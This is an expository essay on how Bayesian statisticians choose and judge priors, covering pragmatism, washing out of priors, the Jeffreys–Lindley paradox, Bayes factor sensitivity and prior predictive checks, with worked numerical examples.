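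In *Kinds of Bayesians*, Kass (2006) still called subjectivism the proper foundation for Bayesian inference, but suggested "pragmatic Bayesian" as a better name than "objective Bayesian" for people who use default priors. In *Statistical Inference*, Kass (2011) proposed statistical pragmatism, which treats the subjective interpretation of a posterior as helpful but not fundamental. It places data in the real world, and random variables, parameters, priors, confidence intervals and posterior probabilities in a theoretical world that the statistician constructs. Assuming that the data are normally distributed then means that, for the purpose at hand, they vary in much the way that a random sample from a normal distribution would.

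His worked example has 49 observations with a mean of 10.2, modelled as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. The average of 49 such draws has a standard deviation of 1/√49, or 1/7, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. This gives the interval 10.2 ± 2/7, roughly 9.91 to 10.49.

A frequentist reads the 95% as a property of the procedure. If one drew infinitely many samples of 49 and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain μ.

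A Bayesian adds a normal prior for μ, with mean μ₀ and variance τ². The posterior is also normal, with

mean = [τ²/(1/49 + τ²)] × 10.2 + [(1/49)/(1/49 + τ²)] × μ₀ and variance = 1/(49 + 1/τ²).

With a very wide prior, such as μ₀ = 0 and τ = 10, the data get a weight of 0.9998 and the posterior mean is 10.198. The interval is practically the same, and the Bayesian says μ lies in it with probability 0.95.

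A pragmatist puts both the Bayesian and the frequentist statements in the subjunctive. The Bayesian statement is that if the data were a random sample from this model, and if the prior held, the probability that μ lies between 9.91 and 10.49 would be 0.95. The frequentist statement is that if one were to draw a sample in this way, the interval would have probability 0.95 of covering μ, which doesn't require imagining endless repetitions. Either conclusion is useful to the extent that the theoretical world matches the real one. Kass suggests that most practising statisticians are "subjunctivists" in this sense, though he bases this on his own experience and on watching colleagues, not on a measurement.

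The example makes the matter look easier than it is, because its prior has no effect on the conclusion. If earlier experiments had suggested a prior centred on 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about 9.83 to 10.30. The pragmatic reading would still be available, but the conclusion would now depend on whether the prior matches anything real, which the data can do little to settle. The 49 observations can show that their spread is not 1 or that their distribution is lopsided, but they all share a single μ, so they reveal little about whether the distribution assigned to μ was a good one.

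Kass builds probability up from simple chance devices such as dice and shuffled cards. In *Bayesian Statistical Pragmatism*, a comment in the same journal issue, Gelman (2011) agrees and adds a second basis, calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A prior for a drug's response rate isn't based on a chance device, but it can be compared with the response rates of other drugs. The Beta(10, 10) prior puts 90% of its probability between 0.32 and 0.68. If about nine in ten comparable drugs turned out to have response rates in that range, the prior would be calibrated in this respect. The result would depend on which drugs one counted as comparable, and Gelman grants that choosing them takes scientific judgement.

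Gelman rejects two claims in Kass's article. The first is that the only solid foundation for Bayesian inference is subjective. He argues that most of the force of a Bayesian analysis usually comes from the likelihood, and that the choices behind a likelihood can be called subjective too, so he prefers the word "assumptions". The second is that scientists fundamentally believe the theoretical and real worlds are aligned. Gelman says he has often used models with clear flaws, including some that did not fit the data well, and still found them useful. This standard is less demanding than Kass's, and it raises the question of what the models were useful for.

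### Four meanings of "useful"

A prior can be useful because it leads to accurate predictions. After seven responses in ten patients, the flat prior gives the eleventh patient a 0.667 chance of responding and the sceptical prior gives 0.567. If most drugs of this kind help about half of patients, the sceptical figure will be closer to the drug's true response rate on average.

A sceptical prior can also be useful because it makes estimates more stable. One more responder among the ten raises the posterior mean by 1/12, or 0.083, under the flat prior, and by 1/30, or 0.033, under the sceptical one. An analyst who must publish an estimate after each small trial may value that stability. However, the sceptical prior underestimates the response rate of an exceptional drug. If the true rate is 0.9 and nine of ten patients respond, the sceptical estimate is 0.633 and the flat one 0.833.

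A prior that predicts well does not necessarily lead to good decisions, because a decision may depend on a single threshold. The company with the 0.8 rule goes ahead under the flat prior and stops under the sceptical one, and the cost of either mistake has no fixed relation to how well the prior predicts. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) takes this sense of usefulness furthest. It argues that nothing in Savage's derivation of a person's probabilities from preferences makes them the person's beliefs about the world, and that a rational prior may simply be whichever one gives the best-performing procedure. In one of its examples, the subjective Bayesian's estimator varies slightly less than a frequentist rival, but it is badly biased if there is a modest correlation that the prior had ruled out. One can construct a formal prior that reproduces the frequentist estimator, though it would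 not represent anyone's opinion.

Finally, a prior may be useful because other people will accept the results. Kass wrote in 2006 that he would be reluctant to report a posterior probability in a scientific context unless the data outweighed every relevant prior. By that standard, the ten-patient trial does not justify publishing any single posterior, because the answer depends so much on the prior. But a prior can reassure colleagues without giving a useful answer. D'Agostini suspects that physicists favour the prior 1/σ for small samples partly because its answer coincides with a respected frequentist one and partly because the mathematics is simple, which reminds him of the drunk who looks for his key under the streetlamp. That prior produced the 9.5-centimetre margin on the width of a page, which is useless as a measurement.

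Treating a prior as a device rather than a belief also forfeits some of the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning. Good proved that using free information never makes the expected outcome of a decision worse, as judged by one's own prior. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers "pragmatic Bayesians", who update because it usually works well, and argues that with small samples they might do better to ignore the data.

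Suppose that the standard treatment helps half of patients, and that a doctor gives a new drug to one patient before choosing a treatment for the next. With a flat prior on the drug's response rate, the doctor will use the drug again if the first patient responds and return to the standard treatment otherwise. Under this prior, the next patient has a 0.583 chance of responding (half of 2/3 plus half of 1/2), compared with 0.5 on the standard treatment. But if the drug helps only 45% of patients, the chance is 0.478 (0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5), so the next patient would have been better off if the doctor had never tried the drug. A doctor who sincerely holds the flat prior has no reason to expect this result, but one who adopted it as a convenient default might expect it, knowing that such drugs usually do a little worse than the standard.

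*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reaches a similar result for investigators who look at the data as they arrive and stop when they like the results. The simulations that seem to show this is harmless draw the true effects from the same prior that the analysis uses. When priors are set partly by knowledge and partly by default or convenience, optional stopping is a problem for all but one special class of them. A pragmatist therefore cannot rely on these guarantees and has to check performance directly, for instance by simulation.

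### What the analyst's intuition consists of

A pragmatist who says that an analyst chose a prior by intuition is not claiming any special insight. Most of what goes by that name is learned, and an experienced analyst can often say where it came from. (Whether evolution also gave people serviceable expectations is a separate question.)

Much prior knowledge is familiarity with similar problems. D'Agostini points to the international standards body's guide to measurement uncertainty, which covers uncertainties that do not come from repeated readings. An evaluator estimates these by scientific judgement, drawing on earlier measurements, experience of the instruments and materials, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates and handbooks. Similarly, a carpenter who has made thousands of measurements can take a new one just once and say how far out it might be.

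Knowledge of rough magnitudes is closely tied to this. D'Agostini, for example, expects a ruler to err by about a millimetre, and he turns this into a prior by treating the logarithm of σ, in millimetres, as normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. The 0.4 need not be exact. He would not mind an error of 20% or even 50% in the stated uncertainty, since other sources of error are usually as large.

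The analyst also needs a sense of when output looks wrong. D'Agostini imagines a physicist who runs a one-square-metre detector for a day, looking for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that nobody has convincingly observed. The detector records none. A flat prior gives 95% probability that the flux is below 3 monopoles per square metre per day, or 1,095 a year, and the physicist might publish that limit without hesitation. But the same posterior implies a 5% chance that the flux is higher, and the physicist knows that detectors of around a thousand square metres have run for years without a convincing signal. No one who knew this would accept odds of 19 to 1 on a higher flux, so the flat prior left out something the physicist knew.

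For routine measurements, D'Agostini suggests computing the answer with a flat prior and modeling a prior carefully only if the result "disturbs" you. One objection is that a result can disturb people because it is unwelcome, and they could then revise the prior to get the answer they prefer. He replies that they already had the relevant knowledge, and that comparing it with the result makes them conscious of it.

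Good's "device of imaginary results" is safer because the analyst uses it before seeing the real data. Suppose the analyst of the drug trial imagines that all ten patients respond, and judges that even then the next patient would have only a two-in-three chance of responding. A Beta(a, a) prior would make that chance (a + 10)/(2a + 10), and setting this equal to 2/3 gives a = 10, which is the sceptical prior. Under the flat prior the chance would be 11/12, so an analyst who finds that figure too high knows that the flat prior is the wrong one to use.

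### Law and toolbox

Someone who chooses priors for their usefulness might still hold that an ideal answer exists and that experience helps to approach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argues for such an ideal in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, even if the person inside cannot find it. That person may do best to follow the left wall, but comparing that route with the shortest path shows that there is room for improvement. In Yudkowsky's view, exact Bayesian updating is like the shortest path. It is often impossible to compute, just as a perfectly efficient heat engine is impossible to build, but no statistical method can do better on average with the same evidence. He bases this on theorems showing that for any incoherent strategy, some alternative does better. The Dutch book is the simplest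 case.

David Chapman, whose Twitter remarks Yudkowsky quotes to illustrate the toolbox view, describes rationality as "a bag of tricks that are more-or-less applicable in different situations". LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* notes that a toolbox thinker may use Bayes' theorem every day without treating it as the standard for judging everything else.

The law view is most helpful for explaining why a tool fails. Suppose several hospitals test the same drug, and an analyst wants a prior for the response rate at each. A popular shortcut, empirical Bayes, estimates the spread of rates among hospitals from the data and then treats the estimate as exact. The full calculation puts a prior on the spread and averages over its possible values. Good regarded the shortcut as an approximation to the full calculation, and *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) argues that students who learn it this way can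 recognise where it will go wrong. For example, with three hospitals and similar results, the estimated spread may be zero. The shortcut then treats the hospitals as identical, while the full calculation still allows for differences between them. Someone who knows only that the shortcut usually works would not know to expect this.

The toolbox view also has a strong case, especially on priors. The length of a path does not depend on who walks it, but the theorem about updating is relative to a starting point. It shows that analysts who depart from Bayes' theorem must expect to do worse, as judged by their own priors. It therefore does not rank the flat and sceptical priors, or Carnap's values of λ. Chapman doubts whether a standard that nobody can meet even in principle is a good thing to have, and this doubt also has some force when the calculation that defines the standard starts from a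 prior chosen for convenience.

Statistical practice also supports the toolbox view. Kass and his colleagues reported more than a dozen analyses in one paper on nerve cells, some frequentist and some Bayesian, and later built a frequentist test around a Bayesian method for smoothing curves. In simulations of such experiments, the smoothing method's 95% intervals covered the true value about as often as they should. That is a reason to trust the intervals even if no one can name the ideal calculation that the method approximates. Yudkowsky accepts that some people mistake their current method for the ideal, such as a trader who assumes that mortgage defaults are independent because the mathematics is neater.

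D'Agostini, who belongs to neither party, defends subjective priors on practical grounds, from the point of view of an "experienced scientist". In his account, the people who get stuck on priors are those who adopt Bayesian methods in a purely utilitarian spirit, because simulations showed that the formulas work. They often retreat to frequentist methods. Those who accept that a prior expresses their beliefs can be more relaxed. They may model it carefully, ignore it when the data overwhelm it, or publish only the likelihood when the prior matters too much. They may even skip Bayes' theorem and ask an expert directly for a range.

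This approach is as flexible as any toolbox, but D'Agostini insists on separating belief from convenience, and he does so by requiring people to bet at the odds they state. A careful pragmatist agrees with most of his complaints, since an interval that a carpenter would find absurd is not useful either. But if a prior gives reliable intervals in repeated trials even though no one would bet on it, it is a mistake by D'Agostini's principles, while a pragmatist would keep using it.

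## When does the choice of prior change the answer?

With enough data, D'Agostini and a pragmatist can disagree about a prior and still publish nearly the same result. If 700 of 1,000 patients respond, rather than seven of ten, the posterior mean is 0.6996 under the flat prior, 0.6998 under Jeffreys' prior and 0.696 under the sceptical prior. The flat and sceptical means differ by less than 0.004, compared with 0.100 in the ten-patient trial, and statisticians describe this as the data washing out the prior.

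### How data wash out a prior

A Beta prior can be treated as data from imaginary patients, which explains why its influence washes out as real patients accumulate. Suppose two analysts hold priors worth κ patients each, with different means. After n real patients, the gap between their posterior means is κ/(κ + n) times the initial gap. A sceptic with a Beta(10, 10) prior and an optimist with a Beta(14, 6) prior, each worth 20 patients, start 0.2 apart. The gap is 0.133 after 10 patients and 0.004 after 1,000. Weaker priors wash out sooner. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to success rates estimated from a few outcomes, with priors worth two observations. After 31 outcomes, the gap has shrunk by 93.9%, so even prior means of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to estimates within 0.05 of each other.

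The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to models in which the prior does not act like imaginary data. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable), with variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information in the data. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior. In the large trial, the centre is 0.7 and the information is 1,000/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4,762, so the standard deviation is 1/√4,762 = 0.0145. The 95% interval is therefore 0.672 to 0.728. Under the sceptical prior it is 0.668 to 0.724.

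A frequentist would compute the same interval, so if the model is correct, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of large trials, whichever reasonable prior the analyst chose. The prior's influence also shrinks faster than the uncertainty. As the sample grows from ten patients to 1,000, the posterior standard deviation under the flat prior falls ninefold, while the gap between the posterior means under the flat and sceptical priors falls 28-fold.

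*A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (Dehaene, 2019) sets out three conditions for the theorem. First, the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true value. If the prior rules out response rates above 0.6 and the true rate is higher, the posterior will concentrate near 0.6 however much data is collected. Second, the posterior must close in on the true value as data accumulate, which cannot happen if two parameter values fit all possible data equally well. Third, the likelihood must be smooth near the true value, with a definite peak there. The usual theorem also assumes a fixed number of parameters, and *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains why the result is harder to obtain as that number grows.

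Even when the conditions hold, the theorem describes a limit, so an analyst has to decide whether a particular sample is large enough. Dehaene points out that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but with constants that are hard to estimate, and that the result covers typical data sets and isn't guaranteed to hold for the one at hand. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests that the approximation becomes trustworthy at several hundred to several thousand observations, but this is a rule of thumb from one simulated example.

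The total number of patients can also be misleading in trials that steer new patients towards whichever treatment is doing best so far. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that priors lose their influence in such trials too, but perhaps very slowly. The most efficient schemes assign patients to the worse treatment in numbers that grow only with the logarithm of the total. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 patients then adds about as many patients to that treatment as going from 100 to 1,000 did, so a prior on its response rate can stay influential in a very large trial.

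Du and his co-authors also found cases in which all reasonable priors lead to the same interval, but that interval misses the true value more often than it should. This can happen when two treatments are equally good and a common allocation rule assigns patients in batches. The standard frequentist interval matches the Bayesian one and has the same problem. Agreement among priors therefore doesn't rule out other sources of error, such as how the data were collected.

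### A success rate near 100%

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood*, compare two possible results of 75 trials. If 40 succeed, the choice of prior hardly matters, since the mean success rate is 0.5325 under the flat prior and 0.5329 under Jeffreys' prior. If all 75 succeed, the expected failure rate is 1.3% (1/77) under the flat prior and 0.66% (0.5/76) under Jeffreys' prior, which means 13 or about seven failures in the next thousand patients. The 95% upper limits on the failure rate are 3.9% and 2.5%.

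This happens because 75 straight successes show that the failure rate is small but not how small. A failure rate of 1% would produce them 47% of the time and a rate of zero always would, so the likelihood barely distinguishes the two. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight next to zero than the flat prior does, and the data do little to correct either one. Haldane's prior gives no usable answer because its posterior has an infinite total, although it would have been harmless after 40 successes in 75.

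More data of the same kind do not remove the relative disagreement. After 7,500 successes in 7,500 trials, each prior gives a tiny expected failure rate, but the flat prior's is still twice the other's. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the drug usually works, but it doubles the expected bill for someone who must insure against failures.

### A small effect measured imprecisely

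Whether the choice of prior changes the answer depends less on the size of the sample than on how precisely it measures the quantity of interest. *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) compares two priors for a positive quantity, one flat on the quantity and one flat on its logarithm. For a measurement of 3.0 ± 0.5, the two posteriors nearly coincide, with peaks at 3.0 and 2.9. For 5.0 ± 2.0, the peaks are at 5 and 4, and the shapes are very different. The second measurement is compatible with a wider range of values, and the logarithmic prior gives much more weight to the low end of that range than to the high end.

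A survey of thousands of people can still give an imprecise answer to a particular question. "Beautiful parents have more daughters" (Kanazawa, 2007) used a survey of about 3,000 people. Interviewers had rated the attractiveness of adolescents from 1 to 5, and the survey later recorded the sex of their children. In a regression across the whole scale, a two-point increase in attractiveness was associated with 3.0 percentage points more girls (standard error 2.7), which is weak evidence of a relationship. The published paper instead compared the most attractive category with all the others and reported a difference of 8 percentage points (standard error 3.3).

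Gelman and his co-authors set aside why the paper chose that comparison and reanalysed its estimate of 8 ± 3.3 under three priors. The posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²), the weight Kass's formula gives the data, where τ is the prior standard deviation and s is the standard error.

| Prior for the difference in girl births | Posterior mean | Probability that the difference is positive |
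|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 99.2% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

Changing the scale on which the prior is flat would not help, because all the probabilities involved are close to one half. On any of these scales, a flat prior treats a difference of 8 percentage points as no less plausible than a difference of 0.1. About 48.5% of births are girls, and this share varies very little. It differs by about half a percentage point between white and black Americans, and by a similar or smaller amount between older and younger mothers or between seasons. Attractiveness, as judged once by a survey interviewer, is unlikely to make a larger difference.

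The two informative priors give means of 0.2 and 0.007 points, which differ by a factor of about 25, but nobody would act differently on them. Under both priors, we learn almost nothing from the survey, whose data Gelman and his co-authors call "laughably weak" for this purpose. A sample of 3,000 would be ample for detecting a true difference of 5 points, but the survey would have needed about 300,000 people to bring the standard error down to a third of a point.

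Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, argue that this problem is routine. If an estimate lies one standard error above zero, a flat prior gives a probability of 0.84 that the true effect is positive, which implies betting on it at odds of 5 to 1. Most researchers would call such an estimate indistinguishable from noise. At two standard errors the odds are about 40 to 1. They reason that researchers usually plan studies just large enough to detect the effect they hope for, so true effects tend to be no larger than about the standard error. A normal prior with a standard deviation equal to the standard error lowers the probability to 0.76 at one standard error and 0.92 at two. Gelman and Yao did not tally real bets, so the argument rests on their account of how researchers design studies, but it explains why a flat prior, which looks cautious, can produce overconfident conclusions.

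The choice of prior can matter even in large samples, because analysts with more data tend to ask more detailed questions. If they divide a trial's 1,000 patients into forty groups of 25 by age, sex and clinic, a prior equivalent to data from twenty patients gets 44% of the weight in each group's estimate.

### Bayes factors and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The choice of prior can matter when testing whether an effect exists, even when the estimate of its size is precise. The usual Bayesian tool for such tests is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives their posterior odds.

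Let x be an estimate of an effect θ with standard error s. The null hypothesis is that θ = 0, and it predicts that x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The alternative is that θ is not zero, with a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. It predicts that x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s² + τ². Dividing the first density by the second gives the factor in favour of the null:

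BF = √(1 + k) × exp(−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)), where z = x/s and k = τ²/s².

Suppose s = 1 and the estimate is 2.5, so that z = 2.5. The last column below assumes that the alternative is true.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Factor for the null | Probability of the null, from even odds | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.14 to 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.53 to 4.43 |
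| 100 | 4.4 | 0.81 | 0.54 to 4.46 |

Widening the prior from τ = 10 to τ = 100 barely moves the interval, but it turns mild evidence against the null into fair evidence for the null. The Bayes factor starts to favor the null at τ = 22.6. In estimation, the height of a wide prior is a constant that cancels when the posterior is rescaled, but it does not cancel in the Bayes factor. An alternative with τ = 100 spreads its predictions over hundreds of units, so any particular result, including the observed 2.5, has little probability under it.

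Collecting more data does not remove this dependence on the prior. Cousins (2013) explains in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that the Bayes factor is roughly proportional to τ/s whenever τ is much larger than s, so it stays proportional to τ however precise the measurement becomes. The width of the prior therefore still matters for results near the borderline, but hardly matters for clear ones. At z = 5, the prior would have to be about 270,000 standard errors wide before the factor favoured the null.

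The same formula produces the best-known conflict between Bayesian and frequentist testing. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the null is true. By convention, frequentists reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to z of about 1.96. If z stays at 1.96 while the sample size n increases, the standard error shrinks, so k grows, and the factor for the null grows roughly as √n. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) gives an example with 16,818 observations and a prior as wide as the spread of single observations. The factor is 19, so someone who began at even odds gives the null a probability of 95%, while the p-value is 0.05.

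Dennis Lindley made the paradox famous in 1957, though Harold Jeffreys had derived it in the 1930s. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it through 16 of Jeffreys' articles and two of his books, and argue that he saw it as a consequence of any sensible measure of evidence. In Robert's case, a typical effect under the alternative would lie around 130 standard errors from zero. An estimate less than two standard errors from zero is slightly unusual under the null but would be a remarkable coincidence under that alternative.

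Robert adds that the sequence is artificial. If there is a real effect, z grows with the sample instead of staying at 1.96, and both methods reject the null. He finds it more instructive to keep the data fixed and widen the prior. The test then eventually favors the null, whatever the estimate, so an improper flat prior, which is often acceptable for estimation, is unusable for testing an exact null.

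Statisticians also disagree about whether an exact null makes sense. Gelman doubts that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, while Cousins points out that physicists seriously believe some exact nulls, such as that the photon's mass is zero. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox does not require an exact null, because it arises whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's.

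Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, thinks this sensitivity to the prior undermines the claim that Bayes factors summarise the evidence in the data. In one example, 50 observations give z = 2. An analyst with τ = 0.8 gets a factor of 0.83, which favours the alternative, and one with τ = 1.5 gets 1.47, which favours the null. This reversal is minor, because both factors are so close to 1 that neither analyst has learned much. His example of a trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96 is more troubling, because the factor runs from 0.62 at τ = 0.05 to 20.7 at τ = 2.

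Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis. "There is an effect of about 0.05" and "there is an effect of about 2" are different claims, so they ought to get different answers. Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* adds an argument from coherence, that a measure of evidence that ignored the prior could not combine batches of data consistently. In its example, ten pairs of patients compare a treatment with a sham, and the treated patient does better in five pairs. Against a flat prior on the success rate, the Bayes factor is 2.71 in favour of no difference. Suppose the five successes came first. They favour a difference by 5.33. If the analyst went back to the flat prior for the five failures, these would also favour a difference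 by 5.33, and two batches of evidence for a difference would combine into evidence against one. If the analyst instead starts the second batch from Beta(6, 1), the posterior from the first, the failures favour no difference by 14.44. Dividing this by 5.33 gives 2.71, the same factor as for all ten pairs together.

The argument shows that the dependence on τ is unavoidable. It does not justify choosing τ = 100 because that value was convenient and had done no harm in estimation, since the resulting test is of a hypothesis nobody holds. Gelman and Yao observe that physicists usually understand their units well enough to set a prior to within an order of magnitude, but an error of that size still changes the factor about tenfold. By Lovric's analysis, the factor for the null is smallest when k = z² − 1. At z = 2.5 the minimum is 0.18, so whatever the value of τ, no normal prior centred on zero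 can make these data favour the alternative by more than about 5.5 to 1.

### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Sometimes the data determine a combination of parameters, but the estimates of the individual parameters still depend on the prior. If a drug works only in patients who take their pills, the response rate is a × r, where a is the share who take the pills and r is the response rate among them. If a trial records only responses, and 700 of 1,000 patients respond, then a × r is about 0.7. A trial of a million patients would estimate this product more precisely, but it could not distinguish a = 0.7, r = 1 from a = 1, r = 0.7. With flat priors on both parameters, the estimate of r settles at 0.84. An analyst who expects good compliance, and puts a Beta(10, 1) prior on a, gets 0.77. Adding patients would not bring the two estimates together, but counting leftover pills might,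 because it provides information about a.

Gelman and his co-authors give a less obvious example, the Gaussian process, a model for an unknown curve such as temperature over time. It assumes that the heights of the curve at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, with a covariance that falls as the points move apart. For points t and u it can take the form

cov = σ² × exp(−κ|t − u|),

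where σ² is the variance of the curve at any one point and 1/κ is its range, the distance over which heights remain correlated. An analyst who observes one such curve between times 0 and 1 can add more and more points, but they are ever closer together. Over a short gap d, the average squared change in height is 2σ²(1 − exp(−κd)), which is close to 2σ²κd. Closely spaced points therefore reveal the product σ²κ and almost nothing else.

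With σ² = 1 and κ = 2, the average squared change over a gap of 0.01 is 0.0396. With σ² = 4 and κ = 0.5, it is 0.0399. The two versions are practically interchangeable for filling in the curve between observations. Far beyond the last observation, the standard deviation is 1 under the first version and 2 under the second, and the choice between them depends largely on the prior. A prior on κ that puts little weight on short ranges also pushes the estimate of σ upwards, even if the analyst did not intend this. One remedy is to set the prior directly on the direction the data cannot resolve, for instance by putting little weight on ranges much longer than the observed interval. Gelman and his co-authors know of no general method for finding such directions in complicated models.

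A large number of parameters can have a similar effect. In a model where 100 patient characteristics, each coded +1 or −1, raise or lower the log odds of responding, a normal prior with standard deviation 1 looks modest for each coefficient. But it gives each patient's log odds a standard deviation of 10, which means a 77% chance that the response probability is above 95% or below 5%. The analyst has unintentionally assumed that the drug is nearly certain to work or nearly certain to fail for most patients.

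### A test to apply

A reader can check whether a dispute over priors matters by calculating the number the decision depends on under two priors that informed people would defend. If both lead to the same decision, the dispute need not be settled first. Barlow similarly advises particle physicists to try several priors and to treat a wide spread of results as a sign of how little the experiment has measured. The check should use the number the decision depends on because two priors can nearly agree on one quantity and differ substantially on another. After 75 successes in 75 trials, the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior give similar success rates of 98.7% and 99.3%, but the failure rate is about twice as high under the flat prior, at 1.3% compared with 0.7%.

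If the decisions differ, the next step is to imagine more data with the same pattern and repeat the calculation. After ten patients, the flat and sceptical priors led the company with the 0.8 rule to opposite decisions. With fourteen responses in twenty patients, the probabilities would be 0.96 under the flat prior and 0.90 under the sceptical one, and the company would go ahead with either. Ten more patients could therefore settle that disagreement. No number of extra patients would settle the disagreement about pills, which needs a different measurement. In a test with a wide alternative, extra data help if there is a real effect. Ten times as many observations would be expected to increase an effect from 2.5 standard errors to about 8, where no sensible prior width changes the conclusion.

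The result of this test depends on which priors the analyst considers defensible. In the ten-patient trial, an analyst who compares only the flat prior with Jeffreys' will find that the choice doesn't change the answer. But if every coherent prior is allowed, including irrational Ira's, some prior will change the answer in any problem. In the study of beautiful parents, existing knowledge about births was enough to rule out the flat prior. When there is less outside evidence, analysts need other ways to judge a prior, such as a full sensitivity analysis.

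## How do statisticians judge whether a prior is useful?

Statisticians usually run a sensitivity analysis near the end of a longer routine called the Bayesian workflow. The analyst writes down a provisional prior, simulates data from it, perhaps consults experts, fits the model, compares its predictions with the data, and revises whatever looks wrong. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues described the routine in the paper *Bayesian workflow* (2020) and expanded it into a book of the same title (2026), which they describe as "not a checklist or cookbook".

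In a blog post, *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), Gelman lists stronger priors and more simulation from the prior among the main changes since his earlier textbook. One reason is the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to recur when other researchers repeated the studies. He and his colleagues learned from it that prior information is often about as informative as the experiment. In that case, the estimate and the centre of the prior should get equal weight, as they do under the prior that Gelman and Yao suggested for noisy studies.

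### Rough magnitudes and software defaults

Gelman and colleagues observe that almost every analysis begins by adapting an earlier one. They treat each part of a model, including the prior, as a placeholder that the analyst can strengthen or replace later, so the first choice is somewhat less critical. At this stage, analysts mostly judge magnitudes.

The code for one chapter of Bürkner and Vehtari's *Prior specification for regression models* (2025) gives an example. Researchers recorded the average reaction times of eighteen people who slept less than three hours a night for a week, which gave 144 measurements. The linear model is reaction time = a + b × days + noise, where b is the slowing per day. People react in roughly a quarter of a second, so the prior for the average reaction time has a mean of 250 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100. The prior for b is normal with mean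 0 and standard deviation 20, which gives 95% probability to changes of less than 39 milliseconds a day in either direction.

This prior for b is weakly informative. It practically excludes a slowing of hundreds of milliseconds a day, but it assigns equal probability to people speeding up and slowing down when they lose sleep, whereas a sleep researcher would expect them to slow down.

A prior of this kind also regularises, which means that it makes estimates more stable by pulling them towards a central value. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the standard deviation of the normal prior on b. If the prior on a is flat, the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

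−Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²/(2σ²) − b²/(2τ²).

Multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable values of a and b are the ones that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) × b².

The first term is the ordinary least-squares criterion, and the second penalises slopes far from zero. Statisticians who use no priors minimise the same expression, a method called ridge regression, and often choose the size of the penalty by testing which value predicts best. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt call regularisation a frequentist goal, since its success depends on how the estimates behave over many possible data sets.

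In the sleep study, σ is about 51 milliseconds, so the factor σ²/τ² is 6.5 when τ is 20 and about 2,600 when τ is 1. Bürkner and Vehtari fit the line with both priors and a third.

| Prior for the slowing per day | Posterior mean (ms per day) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | 11.3 | 7.7 to 15.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.1 |
| Student-t, scale 1, 7 degrees of freedom | 8.1 | 2.9 to 12.5 |

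The Student-t distribution resembles the normal but gives more probability to extreme values. Its penalty grows more slowly for large slopes, so the data can partly outweigh it.

Many analysts would choose the second prior by habit, because a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is a common default. Gelman and colleagues regard it as weak only if the analyst has scaled the problem so that the parameters are around 1 in size, which is not true of a slope in milliseconds per day. If the researchers had recorded reaction times in seconds, the slope would have been 0.011, and the same default would have been extremely wide. Someone who knows the units and typical reaction times can reject the default before seeing any results.

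### Simulating data from the prior

A prior is harder to judge when it describes a quantity that nobody observes. A logistic model, for instance, works with the log odds α of an event and converts them to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). Suppose the analyst of the drug trial gives α a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 because it looks vague. The response rate is below 1% when α is below −4.6 and above 99% when α is above 4.6, so this prior puts about 65% of its probability on response rates below 1% or above 99%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the prior puts only about 0.2% of its probability on those rates.

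Instead of doing this algebra, the analyst can have a program draw a value of α from the prior, convert it to a response rate, simulate twenty patients, and repeat this thousands of times. The results are samples from the prior predictive distribution. In about 73% of the trials simulated with the standard deviation of 10, all twenty patients respond or none do, compared with about 6% when the standard deviation is 1.5. A doctor who doesn't know what log odds are can see from this that the first prior is wrong. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt reduce the test to one question: "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

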